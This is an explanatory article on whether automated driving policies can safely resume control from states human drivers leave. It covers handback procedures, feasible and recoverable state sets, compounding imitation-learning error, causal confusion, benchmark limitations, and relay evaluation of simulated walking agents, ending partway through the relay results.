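# Handing control back to automated driving systems mid-journey: can a policy safely resume from the state a human driver leaves?

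## What does it mean to hand control back to an automated driving system?

An automated driving system is hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle for a sustained period. In most cars that have one, the human and the system each drive part of the journey and transfer control while the car is moving. A handback transfers control from the human to the system, and a takeover does the reverse. Researchers have written far more about takeovers, because giving a fast-moving car to someone who was not watching the road is obviously dangerous. Handbacks pose a different problem, which is that the system has to continue from whatever state the human leaves the car in.

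Suppose a driver on a motorway steers round roadworks by hand. As the car passes the last cone, the driver presses the button that gives control to the system. The car is half a metre left of the lane's centre and still pointing slightly towards the neighbouring lane. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the system's first steering command has to suit the car's position, heading and speed, and perhaps a lorry alongside. The engineers who built the system chose none of these conditions.

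General Motors handles a mild version of this case by asking the driver to steady the car first. GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* instructs drivers who have been steering by hand, for instance to change lanes, to centre the car in the lane and hold the wheel steady until a light bar on the wheel turns from pulsing blue to green. On some models, the driver may have to centre the car before the system becomes available at all, according to Chevrolet's *Super Cruise* page. Tests like this, which a system applies before it accepts control, are called engagement checks. Other checks listed in GM's *Super Cruise 101* are for visible lane markings, a GPS signal and a driver who is paying attention.

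Drivers can hand control back to some systems without pressing a button. Mazda's lane-keeping assistance, which only steers, cancels itself when the driver turns the wheel abruptly, brakes or crosses a lane line. According to Mazda's instructions for owners, *System Operation*, it then resumes automatically once it detects the lines again, which can take up to five seconds. Other systems stay on when the driver steers gently. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the American insurers' road safety institute, IIHS, describes a test for this in which a driver gently moves the car from one side of the lane to the other. Systems that allow such steering take over again with the car near the edge of its lane, and may do so dozens of times on one trip.

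### Who answers for the driving afterwards

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, adopt the principle that whoever is in control after a transfer is responsible for driving safely. This principle does not fit the systems most people own. Super Cruise and Mazda's lane keeping are supervised assistance, in which the software moves the car but the human remains the driver in every other sense. GM TechLink tells owners that they must supervise even while the system is on, and Honda's *About Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* makes owners responsible for safe operation at all times. If a supervised system starts badly from an off-centre position, the person who just let go of the wheel has to notice and take hold of it again.

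Under conditional automation, the system does all the driving on certain roads and in certain conditions. The human may look away but has to take over when the system requests it. Regulators often reserve the term "automated driving system" for these systems and for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, under the draft a United Nations working party adopted in January 2026, an active system performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving. The working party's parent body approved the first global rules that June, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to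 the user while the system is driving, but national law decides who pays after a crash. For safety, the larger change is that nobody has to be watching during the first seconds after the human hands back control.

People sometimes drive driverless vehicles, although no one on board has a duty to drive. A technician may move one across a depot, or a remote operator may steer it past an obstruction. Autoware, an open-source driving software, has separate modes for a nearby operator with a joystick, a remote operator using a web application, and autonomous driving. Autoware's *Operation mode* warns that safety cannot always be guaranteed while the mode changes, such as when the vehicle is switched to autonomous driving at excessive speed. The operator who ordered the change must keep the vehicle safe until it is complete. After that, the vehicle drives itself, and the company that runs it, rather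 than any passenger, is the natural party to answer for the driving. The human driver may also be someone outside the company. A British proposal of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers meet the duty to obey road safety agents by allowing the agent to drive the vehicle. Someone would then have to hand control back to the software from wherever the agent left the vehicle.

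### How a handback proceeds and who starts it

*Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, a 2017 symposium paper by Wintersberger, Green and Riener, gives the fullest description of handing control back, which it divides into three phases. In initialization, the driver or the vehicle switches on the automated functions. The handback itself follows once the automation has control, and the driver may then let go. In re-engagement, the driver turns to something else, such as a phone or a film. These phases mostly describe what the driver does, not when the car has become centred in its lane and steady at a sensible speed. Wintersberger and colleagues left the measurement of vehicle stability to later work.

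In most studies, control changes hands instantly. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest that this may be wrong in the middle of a manoeuvre, where control could instead transfer gradually or after a delay, and possibly at different rates for steering and speed. With a gradual transfer, the roadworks driver and the system would both steer for a second or two. Lu and colleagues call this a dynamic driving state, and others call it shared control.

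Who sets the process going also matters. Lu and colleagues sort transfers by who initiates them, who has control afterwards, and whether the transfer is required or optional. This yields six types, of which three end with the automation in control:

- The driver chooses to hand back. Switching on cruise control on a quiet motorway is the standard example, and the roadworks case belongs here too.
- The driver needs to hand back, because of a heart attack, say, or an overload of information, or because the car is joining a platoon of automated vehicles that human drivers may not enter.
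- The automation takes control itself. Automatic emergency braking already does this for a moment. Wintersberger and colleagues add a driver who has a stroke, is drunk or badly tired, or is driving aggressively.

Lu and colleagues regard optional transfers as less critical for safety because both the human and the automation are usually able to drive. They allow exceptions, such as a driver who hands over in snow that the automation handles worse. They also class every handback that a driver starts as a "passive" transfer, meaning that the party receiving control did not ask for it and may be unprepared. When the driver has no choice but to hand back, they write, the automation's control could be unstable afterwards. These remarks are in tension because "able to drive" does not account for the car's state at the moment of transfer. A system may be able to drive on a given motorway in given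 weather but unable to continue from the car's current angle and speed. The roadworks handback is optional, so it falls among the cases they regard as less critical.

Transfers that the automation starts are likely to be harder still. They happen because the human is driving badly or has stopped driving, so the car will tend to be in a poor position when the system takes over. The system also cannot decline the transfer and wait for the driver to straighten the car.

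Wintersberger and colleagues write that handback "has not been topic of many studies so far and seems less complex". Lu and colleagues also found that experiments had concentrated on takeovers, and they urged researchers not to ignore the other types of transfer. Their survey includes some work from the late 1990s, when engineers planning motorways with a lane reserved for automated cars had to decide where a driver should give up control. One group argued for doing it before the car entered that lane. Handback probably seems simpler because it is simpler for the human, who doesn't have to wake up, look round and work out what is going on.

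Researchers use the terms for transferring control inconsistently, so readers have to check the direction each time. Wintersberger and colleagues use "handover" for the transfer to the driver and "handback" for the transfer to the system, but the first sentence of their summary reverses them. Human factors researchers usually use "take over" to mean a driver taking control when the automation gives it up. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, use it for a self-driving system taking control from a human.

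### Policies, states and training

The most important part of the system here is its policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into driving actions. In recent designs the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Several times a second, it takes in camera images and other measurements and outputs either a steering angle and an acceleration or a short planned path.

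A state is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position, speed and heading, the road and its surface, and the other road users. If the policy keeps a memory of the last few seconds, that memory is also part of the state, and just after a handback it may contain a record of the human's driving or be empty. The policy never has access to the whole state, only to what the sensors pick up.

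In the standard formal model of driving, which Lan and colleagues set out, the policy picks an action in the current state, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The policy then picks again in the new state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

Developers train policies in two main ways, which they often combine. In imitation learning, they collect recordings of driving, usually by humans, and adjust the network until its output for each recorded situation comes close to what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, nearly always in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a crash. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. Either way, the policy learns from a collection of states.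 The state distribution is how often each kind of state occurs in that collection. A distribution shift is a difference between the states in training and those the policy encounters in use.

Testing also comes in two forms. An open-loop test shows the policy recorded situations and compares its answers with the human's, so a bad answer doesn't change which situation comes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine the states it meets next. If a small steering error moves the car, the policy has to continue from the new position. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a policy recovers from an awkward start. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, proposes such a test, with the car placed at a measured distance and angle from the lane's centre.

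### Controllable states, feasible sets and recoverable sets

Some starting states lead to failure no matter who drives, and it would be unfair to blame a policy for failing from them. A state is controllable if at least one way of driving from it avoids failure. (Control engineers use the word for a stricter property, the ability to steer a system to any state.) Lan and colleagues, who introduced the term in this sense, use a practical version that counts a state as controllable if it lies on some high-scoring trajectory with enough of the run still to come. One can then show that a state is controllable by pointing to a driver who succeeded from it. They use this definition to find fair starting points for relay evaluation, a test that starts one trained agent from the middle of another's successful run. It also suggests that most ordinary handbacks begin in controllable states, since the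 human could have gone on driving.

The feasible set of a policy is the set of states from which that policy, left in control, stays safe. Guan and Li (2026) define this formally in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. In each state s, the policy π chooses the action a = π(s), and the rule f gives the next state, f(s, a). A starting state belongs to the feasible set if every later state, without end, is safe. A car that is safe now, in its own lane and several metres from any other vehicle, can therefore already be outside the set because of what its policy is about to do.

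A policy's feasible set cannot be larger than the set of controllable states, because the policy is one of the possible ways of driving. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call the feasible set the policy's safe working area in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This set is often much smaller than it could be.

The recoverable set of a policy consists of the states outside its feasible set from which some other controller could bring the car safely into the feasible set within a finite time. Guan and Li show how these sets can differ, using a simulated motorway with an on-ramp and a construction zone. The car's forward speed is fixed and only its sideways motion can vary. Their policy steers towards the centre of the main road when the car is already close to it, and away from it everywhere else, so the feasible set is a band around the centre line. Another controller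 can bring the car back into the band from a wider region. But some positions on the on-ramp are controllable without being recoverable, meaning that the car can be driven safely from there but cannot safely reach a state where the original policy could resume.

"Recoverable" has other meanings in related work. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for states from which a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, avoids a collision. These states are the backup's feasible set in the terms used above. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) links the word to a backup controller and to a region, verified in advance, where the right control inputs can keep the system indefinitely.

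Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in a single lane, with no room to steer aside, and a stationary obstacle lies 45 m ahead. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. With hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, this car needs about 39 m. It covers the remaining 6 m in 0.24 seconds at its current speed, so the state is controllable if braking starts within about a quarter of a second.

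A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², perhaps because its developers rewarded comfort, would need 625/8, or about 78 m, to stop the same car. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. The state is therefore outside this policy's feasible set, even though it is controllable.

It does lie in the recoverable set. If an emergency controller brakes at 8 m/s² for the first two seconds, the car slows to 9 m/s with 11 m left. The gentle policy needs about 10 m to stop from there, so it can resume control and finish the stop.

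| Distance to obstacle at 25 m/s | Braking at 8 m/s² at once | The policy alone, at most 4 m/s² | Where the state lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | stops | stops | in the policy's feasible set |
| 45 m | stops | hits at about 16 m/s | in its recoverable set |
| 35 m | hits at about 8 m/s | hits at about 19 m/s | not controllable |

Whether a state is controllable depends partly on details that are easy to forget. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 5 m/s² of braking, the shortest stop takes 62.5 m, so no driver could stop within a 45 m gap. An empty lane to the left might make the state controllable again.

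Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the same problem in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a braking limit of 10 m/s² and a reward for braking as little as possible. After ten rounds of training, the policy crashed from fast starts where full braking would have prevented a crash. After 10,000 rounds, its feasible set had grown to nearly the whole controllable set. This is encouraging, but the state here is just two numbers, distance and speed, and a formula gives the boundary.

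No such formula exists for a real car. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) study cars that have begun to slide. They count a car as recovered only when it is close to its path and pointing along it, and when its steering angle, sideways slip, rate of turn, and the rates at which the slip and turn are changing are all small. A car cannot recover from some of the states that fail this test, and no one can write a closed-form expression for the boundary between those states and the recoverable ones. Guan and Li define their sets for a world in which each action has one fixed result, but in traffic the next state also depends on what other drivers do. Almost no state is safe for ever against everything other drivers could do, so a practical test has to use a time limit and accept some rate of failure.

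So no policy can be safe from every possible state. With the obstacle at 35 m, the car crashes whoever drives, and no amount of training changes that. The requirement should cover only controllable states, meaning those from which safe driving is possible, and give most weight to the ones in which people actually hand over control. Evidence can then answer two questions. What share of the controllable states in which drivers hand over control lies inside the policy's feasible set? When a state lies outside that set, can the system detect this in time to refuse control or to let another controller bring the car back into it? Refusing control helps only while there is a driver fit to continue.

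## Why can a policy that drives well fail from a state it did not reach itself?

A policy can drive for hours without a crash and still be unable to continue from many of the states in which people hand back control. The drive tests the policy only in the states that occur along the way, most of which result from its own actions. If it always keeps to the middle of the lane, it never has to get back there from the edge. Training leaves a similar gap, for different reasons in imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Many policies also take in the last few camera frames or the car's speed, so just after a handback, part of their input reflects the human's driving.

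### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, the policy's examples come only from states reached by an expert, which may be a person or a program that drives well. When the policy drives, a slight steering error can take the car a little further left than the expert ever went. The policy has fewer relevant examples there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further still.

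Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for being off the road. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

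J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until the policy first departs from what the expert would have done, it has passed only through the expert's states, so the probability that the first departure comes at a given decision is, on average, at most ε. Over T decisions, the probability of a departure is therefore at most Tε. In the worst case, the policy then incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining decision, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

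The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* makes 20 decisions a second, so T is 1,200 for a one-minute drive. If such a policy departed from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, it would average 0.12 mistakes a minute in the expert's states. The bound allows an expected cost of 144 over that minute, equivalent to about seven seconds off the road.

Some problems come close to this limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, the model has only its own previous prediction, so one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error cancels it. With the same error rate of one in 10,000, their formula gives about 67 wrong predictions in 1,200.

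The growth can be linear if ε is instead the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that in this case

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that a single different action can add to the total cost if the expert does all the driving afterwards. The proof uses imaginary transfers of control. Let the policy make the first few decisions of a drive and the expert make the rest, then let the policy keep control for one decision longer. The total cost can rise only if the policy's extra action differs from the expert's, which has probability ε on average, and it rises by at most u. Extending the policy's turn from no decisions to all T therefore adds at most uTε.

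How much the linear bound improves on the quadratic one depends on u. If a good driver could always correct a mistake within two seconds, u would be at most 40 in the CARLA example and the bound would fall from 144 to 4.8. If a mistake can leave the car in a state from which even an expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. Achieving a low error rate in the states the policy visits also requires suitable training, such as DAgger, in which an expert labels those states.

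Neither bound covers a handback, because both assume that the drive begins in the usual way and both average the error over whole drives, whereas people hand over control at particular moments. Imitation may have an advantage here, because many of these policies learn from human driving. A person who drives normally for a minute and then hands back control could return the car to familiar states and undo any drift the policy had built up. This is an inference, and it holds only if the training recordings contain states like the one at the handback.

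Recordings are often tidier than real driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used a programmed expert that kept to the centre of the lane, drove at a constant 35 km/h on straight roads and never changed lanes or overtook, but they added steering disturbances so that the recordings included some corrections. In the newer CARLA study, 89% of the training examples show straight driving and only 2% show any braking. That study also discarded short clips that mixed straight driving with turning, which removed some of the moments when a car enters a turn. A human who hands over halfway through an overtake would leave either policy in a state for which it has few or no examples.

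In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show how the error bound for ordinary imitation depends on whether the expert visited the same states as the policy. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often the expert did. The policy then performs worse than the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. If the policy reaches a state the expert never visited, C is infinite and only the T²ε bound remains.

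These bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to what usually happens. Spencer and colleagues found that plain imitation did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, which were simple enough for a network to reproduce the expert almost exactly. In the newer CARLA study, a small policy trained on 3.3 hours of driving drove for hours without a collision, although there was no other traffic.

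Compounding error remains a practical problem for larger models. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three planners trained on recorded drives in a photorealistic simulator built from streets in Boston and Singapore. When one of the planners, UniAD, drove the simulated car itself, its prediction errors became much larger, especially for predictions further ahead. On average the three planners completed 39%, 50% and 65% of their routes. Poor graphics cannot explain these results, because on recorded drives, where the planners did not control the car, their errors were nearly the same on simulated images as on real ones. With extra modules trained on deliberately disturbed driving, all three completed more than 93%, so most of the routes were drivable.

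### States that reinforcement learning neglects

In reinforcement learning, the policy gathers its own experience, so it practises mainly in the states it reaches. As it gets better at keeping to its lane, it spends less time near the edge and has fewer chances to learn how to return from there.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect in policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Each state influences the adjustment in proportion to how often the policy visits it. In one of their two-state examples, the policy starts out spending 20% of its time in the second state. Early updates make it stay in the first state more often, and that share falls to about one part in ten million. The reward then stays flat for a very long time, because further improvement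 depends on a state that the policy almost never visits.

Their remedy is a restart distribution, a broad set of states, chosen by the experimenter, from which training runs begin. They prove that a policy trained in this way falls short of the best possible policy, from any new set of starting states, by at most

ε/(1 − γ)² × the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s).

Here μ(s) is how often training restarts in state s, and d*(s) is how often the best policy visits s when it sets off from the new starting states. The discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. ε limits the average improvement that better actions could still bring in the states met during training. If the ratio is large, a small ε doesn't guarantee good driving from the new starting states, because the remaining faults may all lie in states that training seldom visited.

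For a handback the useful quantity is simpler, namely how often one finished policy fails. Let f(s) be the probability that it fails when it starts from state s. Let p(s) be the share of training runs that start in s, and q(s) the share of handbacks that leave the car in s. The failure rate after handbacks is the sum of q(s)f(s) over all states. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(s) gives

Σ q(s)f(s) = Σ [q(s)/p(s)] × p(s)f(s) ≤ C × Σ p(s)f(s),

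where C is now the largest value of q(s)/p(s). The last sum is the failure rate from training starts. So the failure rate after handbacks is at most C times the failure rate in training conditions. Kakade and Langford's proof relies on the same reweighting step.

Suppose that one kind of state, such as a car close to the lane line and pointing across it, makes up 0.5% of the starting states in training but 10% of the states in which human drivers hand back control. Suppose also that the policy fails from 60% of states of this kind and from 0.1% of all others.

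| Starting state | Share of training starts | Share of human-left states | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing across it | 0.5% | 10% | 60% |
| All others | 99.5% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.4% | about 6.1% | |

The same policy fails about fifteen times as often from the states human drivers leave. No kind of state is more than 20 times as common among those states as in training (10/0.5 = 20), so the failure rate can be at most 20 × 0.4% = 8%. The actual rate is lower because about a quarter of the failures in training conditions came from ordinary states, which are slightly rarer among the human-left ones.

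According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), a ratio like C is finite only if the training starts cover every state that occurs among the new ones. If some handbacks happen halfway through an overtake and no training run began there, C is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the failure rate. Grouping states into kinds adds another risk. The 60% has to hold for the awkward states that humans actually leave. If those are further over the line than the ones in training, the true failure rate could exceed 8%.

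The ratio affects learning as well as the final failure rate. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a closely related ratio, which compares the states that the best policy visits with those from which training starts. For some standard methods, the paper's upper bound on the number of training steps needed grows with the square of this ratio. The paper also proves that simple gradient methods cannot avoid this dependence entirely. The natural policy gradient avoids it when the states are few enough to list and the calculations are exact, but neither condition holds for a car in traffic.

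### Why average test scores hide this

If the policy in the table were tested from 1,000 training starts, about five of them would be awkward. The policy would fail from three of those five and from one of the rest. These four failures could look like bad luck, because a second policy that failed 0.4% of the time from every kind of state would have the same score. After handbacks, the second policy would still fail 0.4% of the time, but the first would fail 6.1% of the time.

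Driving benchmarks are often smaller than this. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, has 220 short routes, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). If a test of that size drew its starting states as training did, it would have about a one in three chance of containing no awkward starts. For each route, the main Bench2Drive score multiplies the share completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and then averages the results across routes. One such collision on an otherwise perfect route lowers the overall score by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

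Many tests also begin from ordinary states. Codevilla and colleagues designed the NoCrash benchmark to end a run at any serious collision and begin the next from a safe state. This is a fair way to count crashes per run, but it leaves out the states that matter most for a handback. To expose the weakness in the table, a tester would have to start many runs from each kind of state and report the failures for each kind separately.

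### When the policy's input includes the human's driving

For many policies, the state includes a memory of the recent past, because estimating how fast a lorry alongside is moving, for example, takes several images in a row. But recent images also show what the driver has just been doing, and a policy trained by imitation can rely too heavily on that.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a camera that can see a car's dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can reproduce the driver's actions by braking whenever the light is on. On the road this policy is useless, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Their name for this is causal confusion: the policy relies on something that accompanies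 the expert's actions without causing them.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. The policies still predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but when acting on their own they needed far more demonstrations to do well or failed completely. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although those counts varied a good deal.

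The most common form of this confusion may be copying the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The expert brakes at every step until the change and accelerates at every step after it. At 20 decisions a second, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action would match the expert on 1,199 of the 1,200 decisions in a minute. If the same policy drove the car, it would repeat its own braking and never move off.

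Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy its previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out its last action from recent inputs. Driving meets both conditions. The researchers trained policies on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks and measured how well previous actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's, and the policies that repeated themselves most tended to perform worst. One simulated walker fell because it kept its knee straight when it should have bent it. Some policies controlling a running robot never started to move from rest.

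Codevilla and colleagues found the same failure in simulated cars and named it the inertia problem. Their policy received one image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and then had trouble starting again. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car made no attempt to move for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

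More data could make this worse. In an empty town with new weather, neither of which the policy had seen in training, 4% of runs timed out after training on 10 hours of driving and 42% after training on 100 hours. In the same town with familiar weather, though, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%. Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image helped, because it encouraged the network to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space, but some cars still failed to restart. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports a few such failures even after a fix aimed directly at the problem. It also notes that a stuck car can start moving again when a vehicle in front pulls away and changes the scene.

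De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes about cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues reply that the policy's inputs in the experiments concerned contained all the relevant variables, so enough data from every state would have taught it the right behaviour. They see another case of distribution shift, made worse by feedback. A car that brakes once by mistake receives its own braking as an input and brakes again. The disagreement matters mainly for the remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, training on a wider range of states may be enough, whereas on the causal account the policy has to stop using the misleading input.

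Unusual starting states can help with both. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary a system's starting state to work out which inputs to hide from the policy. They tried this only on two small control problems, balancing a pole and reaching with a simple arm.

These experiments let the policy drive from the start of each run, so applying their results to handbacks is an inference. In Spencer and colleagues' example, the policy's own mistake starts the cycle of braking. After a handback, the human's last action could start it, even if the policy has made no mistake. If the roadworks driver was still steering left when pressing the button, a copying policy would keep steering left. If a driver stops at a red light and then hands over, the policy starts with a speed of zero and only braking in its memory, and on an empty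 road no other car will prompt it to move.

The timing of handovers could make this problem worse. Copying the last action works well as long as the right action stays the same. But people are probably more likely to hand over control when the driving task has just changed, such as at the end of roadworks, which is when repeating the last action is most likely to be wrong.

### Whether current models still rely on the past

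Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners' tendency to "drive by inertia", extending the car's current motion and making too little use of what its cameras show. It attributes this to designs that give the planning part of the network direct access to the car's speed and movement. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models have achieved competitive results using only the car's motion and navigation instructions, and that newer models that use language may have learned shortcuts of their own.

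Lin and colleagues tested how well such a policy drives. AD-MLP, one of their comparison models, had no camera and relied on speed, acceleration, past path and a navigation command. On average, it covered 13% of each route. It still had the best collision score of the nine models compared, presumably because a car that covers little of its route has few chances to hit anything.

Not all policies copy. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on simulated robot arms. Policies that output a single best estimate of the next action still copied, and their actions were more predictable than the demonstrators'. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions, had the opposite fault, with a link between one action and the next that was 10 to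 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Some recent driving models also use diffusion, as does one of the modules that Lin and colleagues added, so we cannot assume, without testing, that a current driving policy copies.

Torne and colleagues corrected this fault by training the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. When the robot acts, their method can also generate several candidate plans and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the robot's actual past actions. Nobody appears to have tried this in a car just after a handback, when the past actions would be the human's. The method would then favour plans that fit the human's style and intentions, which could help in the middle of a lane change but do harm if the human was drifting.

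*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists some ways developers can weaken the dependence on past motion, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and feeding in the predictions of a second model that receives only one frame. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that such methods require retraining the planner and lack an independent standard for deciding which inputs are true causes.

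Failures to react can have other explanations. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in 24 reconstructed scenes, with and without an added hazard ahead. Adding the hazard raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five. The paper attributes the failure to a weak connection between what the model detects and what it does, though a policy that just continued its previous motion would behave the same way.

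The counts of cars that never restart come from the 2019 and 2023 studies, and common benchmarks could easily miss the problem in newer models. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. Bench2Drive's usual protocol also relaxes the time limit and moves penalties for slow driving into a separate efficiency measure. One model, Hydra-NeXt, scored 74 under that protocol and 66 under stricter rules.

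Current models can also fail when they should stop. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested agents in CARLA on gaps of different widths, some passable and some blocked. The learned agents differed most from a programmed expert when the right decision was to stop.

### Memory, tracking, position and route at the switch

Engineers have to decide what the policy's memory contains at the handback. If the software runs in the background while the human drives, the memory holds the human's driving. If it starts afresh, it has to fill the memory with something else. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* uses the last five frames, a quarter of a second, and after a reset the software repeats the first frame until it has five.

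Repeated frames do no harm when the car is parked, because they match what it would have recorded anyway. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), however, the policy would receive five identical images, as if nothing around the car were moving, together with a speed reading of 90 km/h. The car would travel about six metres before real frames replaced all the copies. If every training run began at rest, this combination would never have appeared in training, but whether it leads to a bad steering or braking command is untested.

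Other parts of the system also keep records. The risks described here are inferences from how such components generally work. Tracking software estimates the speed of other vehicles by comparing their positions over time. If it starts only when the human presses the button to hand back control, it may at first have no reliable speed for a lorry alongside, or may not yet have confirmed that the lorry is there. Running the tracker throughout manual driving avoids this delay but uses more computing power.

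The car's estimate of its position may also be out of date. Many systems match what their sensors detect to a stored map and use the previous estimate to narrow the search. If the driver has just followed temporary lanes through roadworks, the map may have been wrong for several minutes. An estimate carried over from that stretch could place the car in the neighbouring lane, so even a policy that steers accurately would head for the wrong centre line.

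A route plan becomes outdated when the human leaves the route, for instance by passing the exit the system had planned to take. A smaller mismatch can occur in the newer CARLA study, whose policy receives a line of points along the road ahead. Where the road branches, the software takes the first branch on its list, which may not be the one the expert is about to take. If a human began a left turn and handed over control in the middle of the junction, the points could lead straight on while the car was already turning.

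## What happened when trained agents took over from one another in simulation?

Lan and colleagues introduced relay evaluation in a 2023 paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They begin with the example of a self-driving system that may have to take control from a human in the middle of a drive, and write that its designers can assume little about the state of the car. The experiments used simulated walking robots, with no cars or humans involved. Walking robots suit the question because a fall is easy to detect and an experimenter can restart the robot from any exact state.

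### How the relay worked

In relay evaluation, an agent takes over partway through a run by a separately trained agent, called the stranger agent. An agent here is a policy plus whatever else it learned in training, such as estimates of future reward.

Lan and colleagues used four robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Humanoid has two legs, two arms and a torso, Walker2d is a pair of legs that moves in a flat plane, Hopper is a single leg, and Ant has four legs. For each robot they trained ten agents with each of four methods, making 160 agents in all:

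- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from a store of past experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- TD3 also learns from stored experience. It keeps two value estimates and trusts the lower one, to avoid undue optimism.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from fresh runs of the current policy and changes the policy a little at a time.
- SA-PPO, used for Humanoid, and ATLA-PPO, used for the other robots, are versions of PPO that train against small, deliberately harmful changes to their observations.

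Each agent took a turn as the stranger, making 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 runs with the highest total reward and sampled five states from each. Every other agent for that robot then had to continue from each of these 500 states for 500 steps. A continuation counted as a failure if the simulator ended it early, which happens when the robot's height or, for some robots, its angle leaves a set range. In practice, this means the robot has fallen.

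Every sampled state was followed by at least 500 more steps of a good run, so all of them counted as controllable. To get a reference rate for each set of states, the researchers also measured how often the strangers fell when they continued from their own states.

### How often the agents fell

In the Humanoid simulation, PPO agents that took over from other PPO agents fell in 81.6% of the states they were left in, compared with a reference rate of 3.9%. SAC agents that took over from other SAC agents fell in 38.0%, compared with 0.92%. Agents trained by the same method controlled the same robot with the same reward, and differed only in the random numbers used in training.

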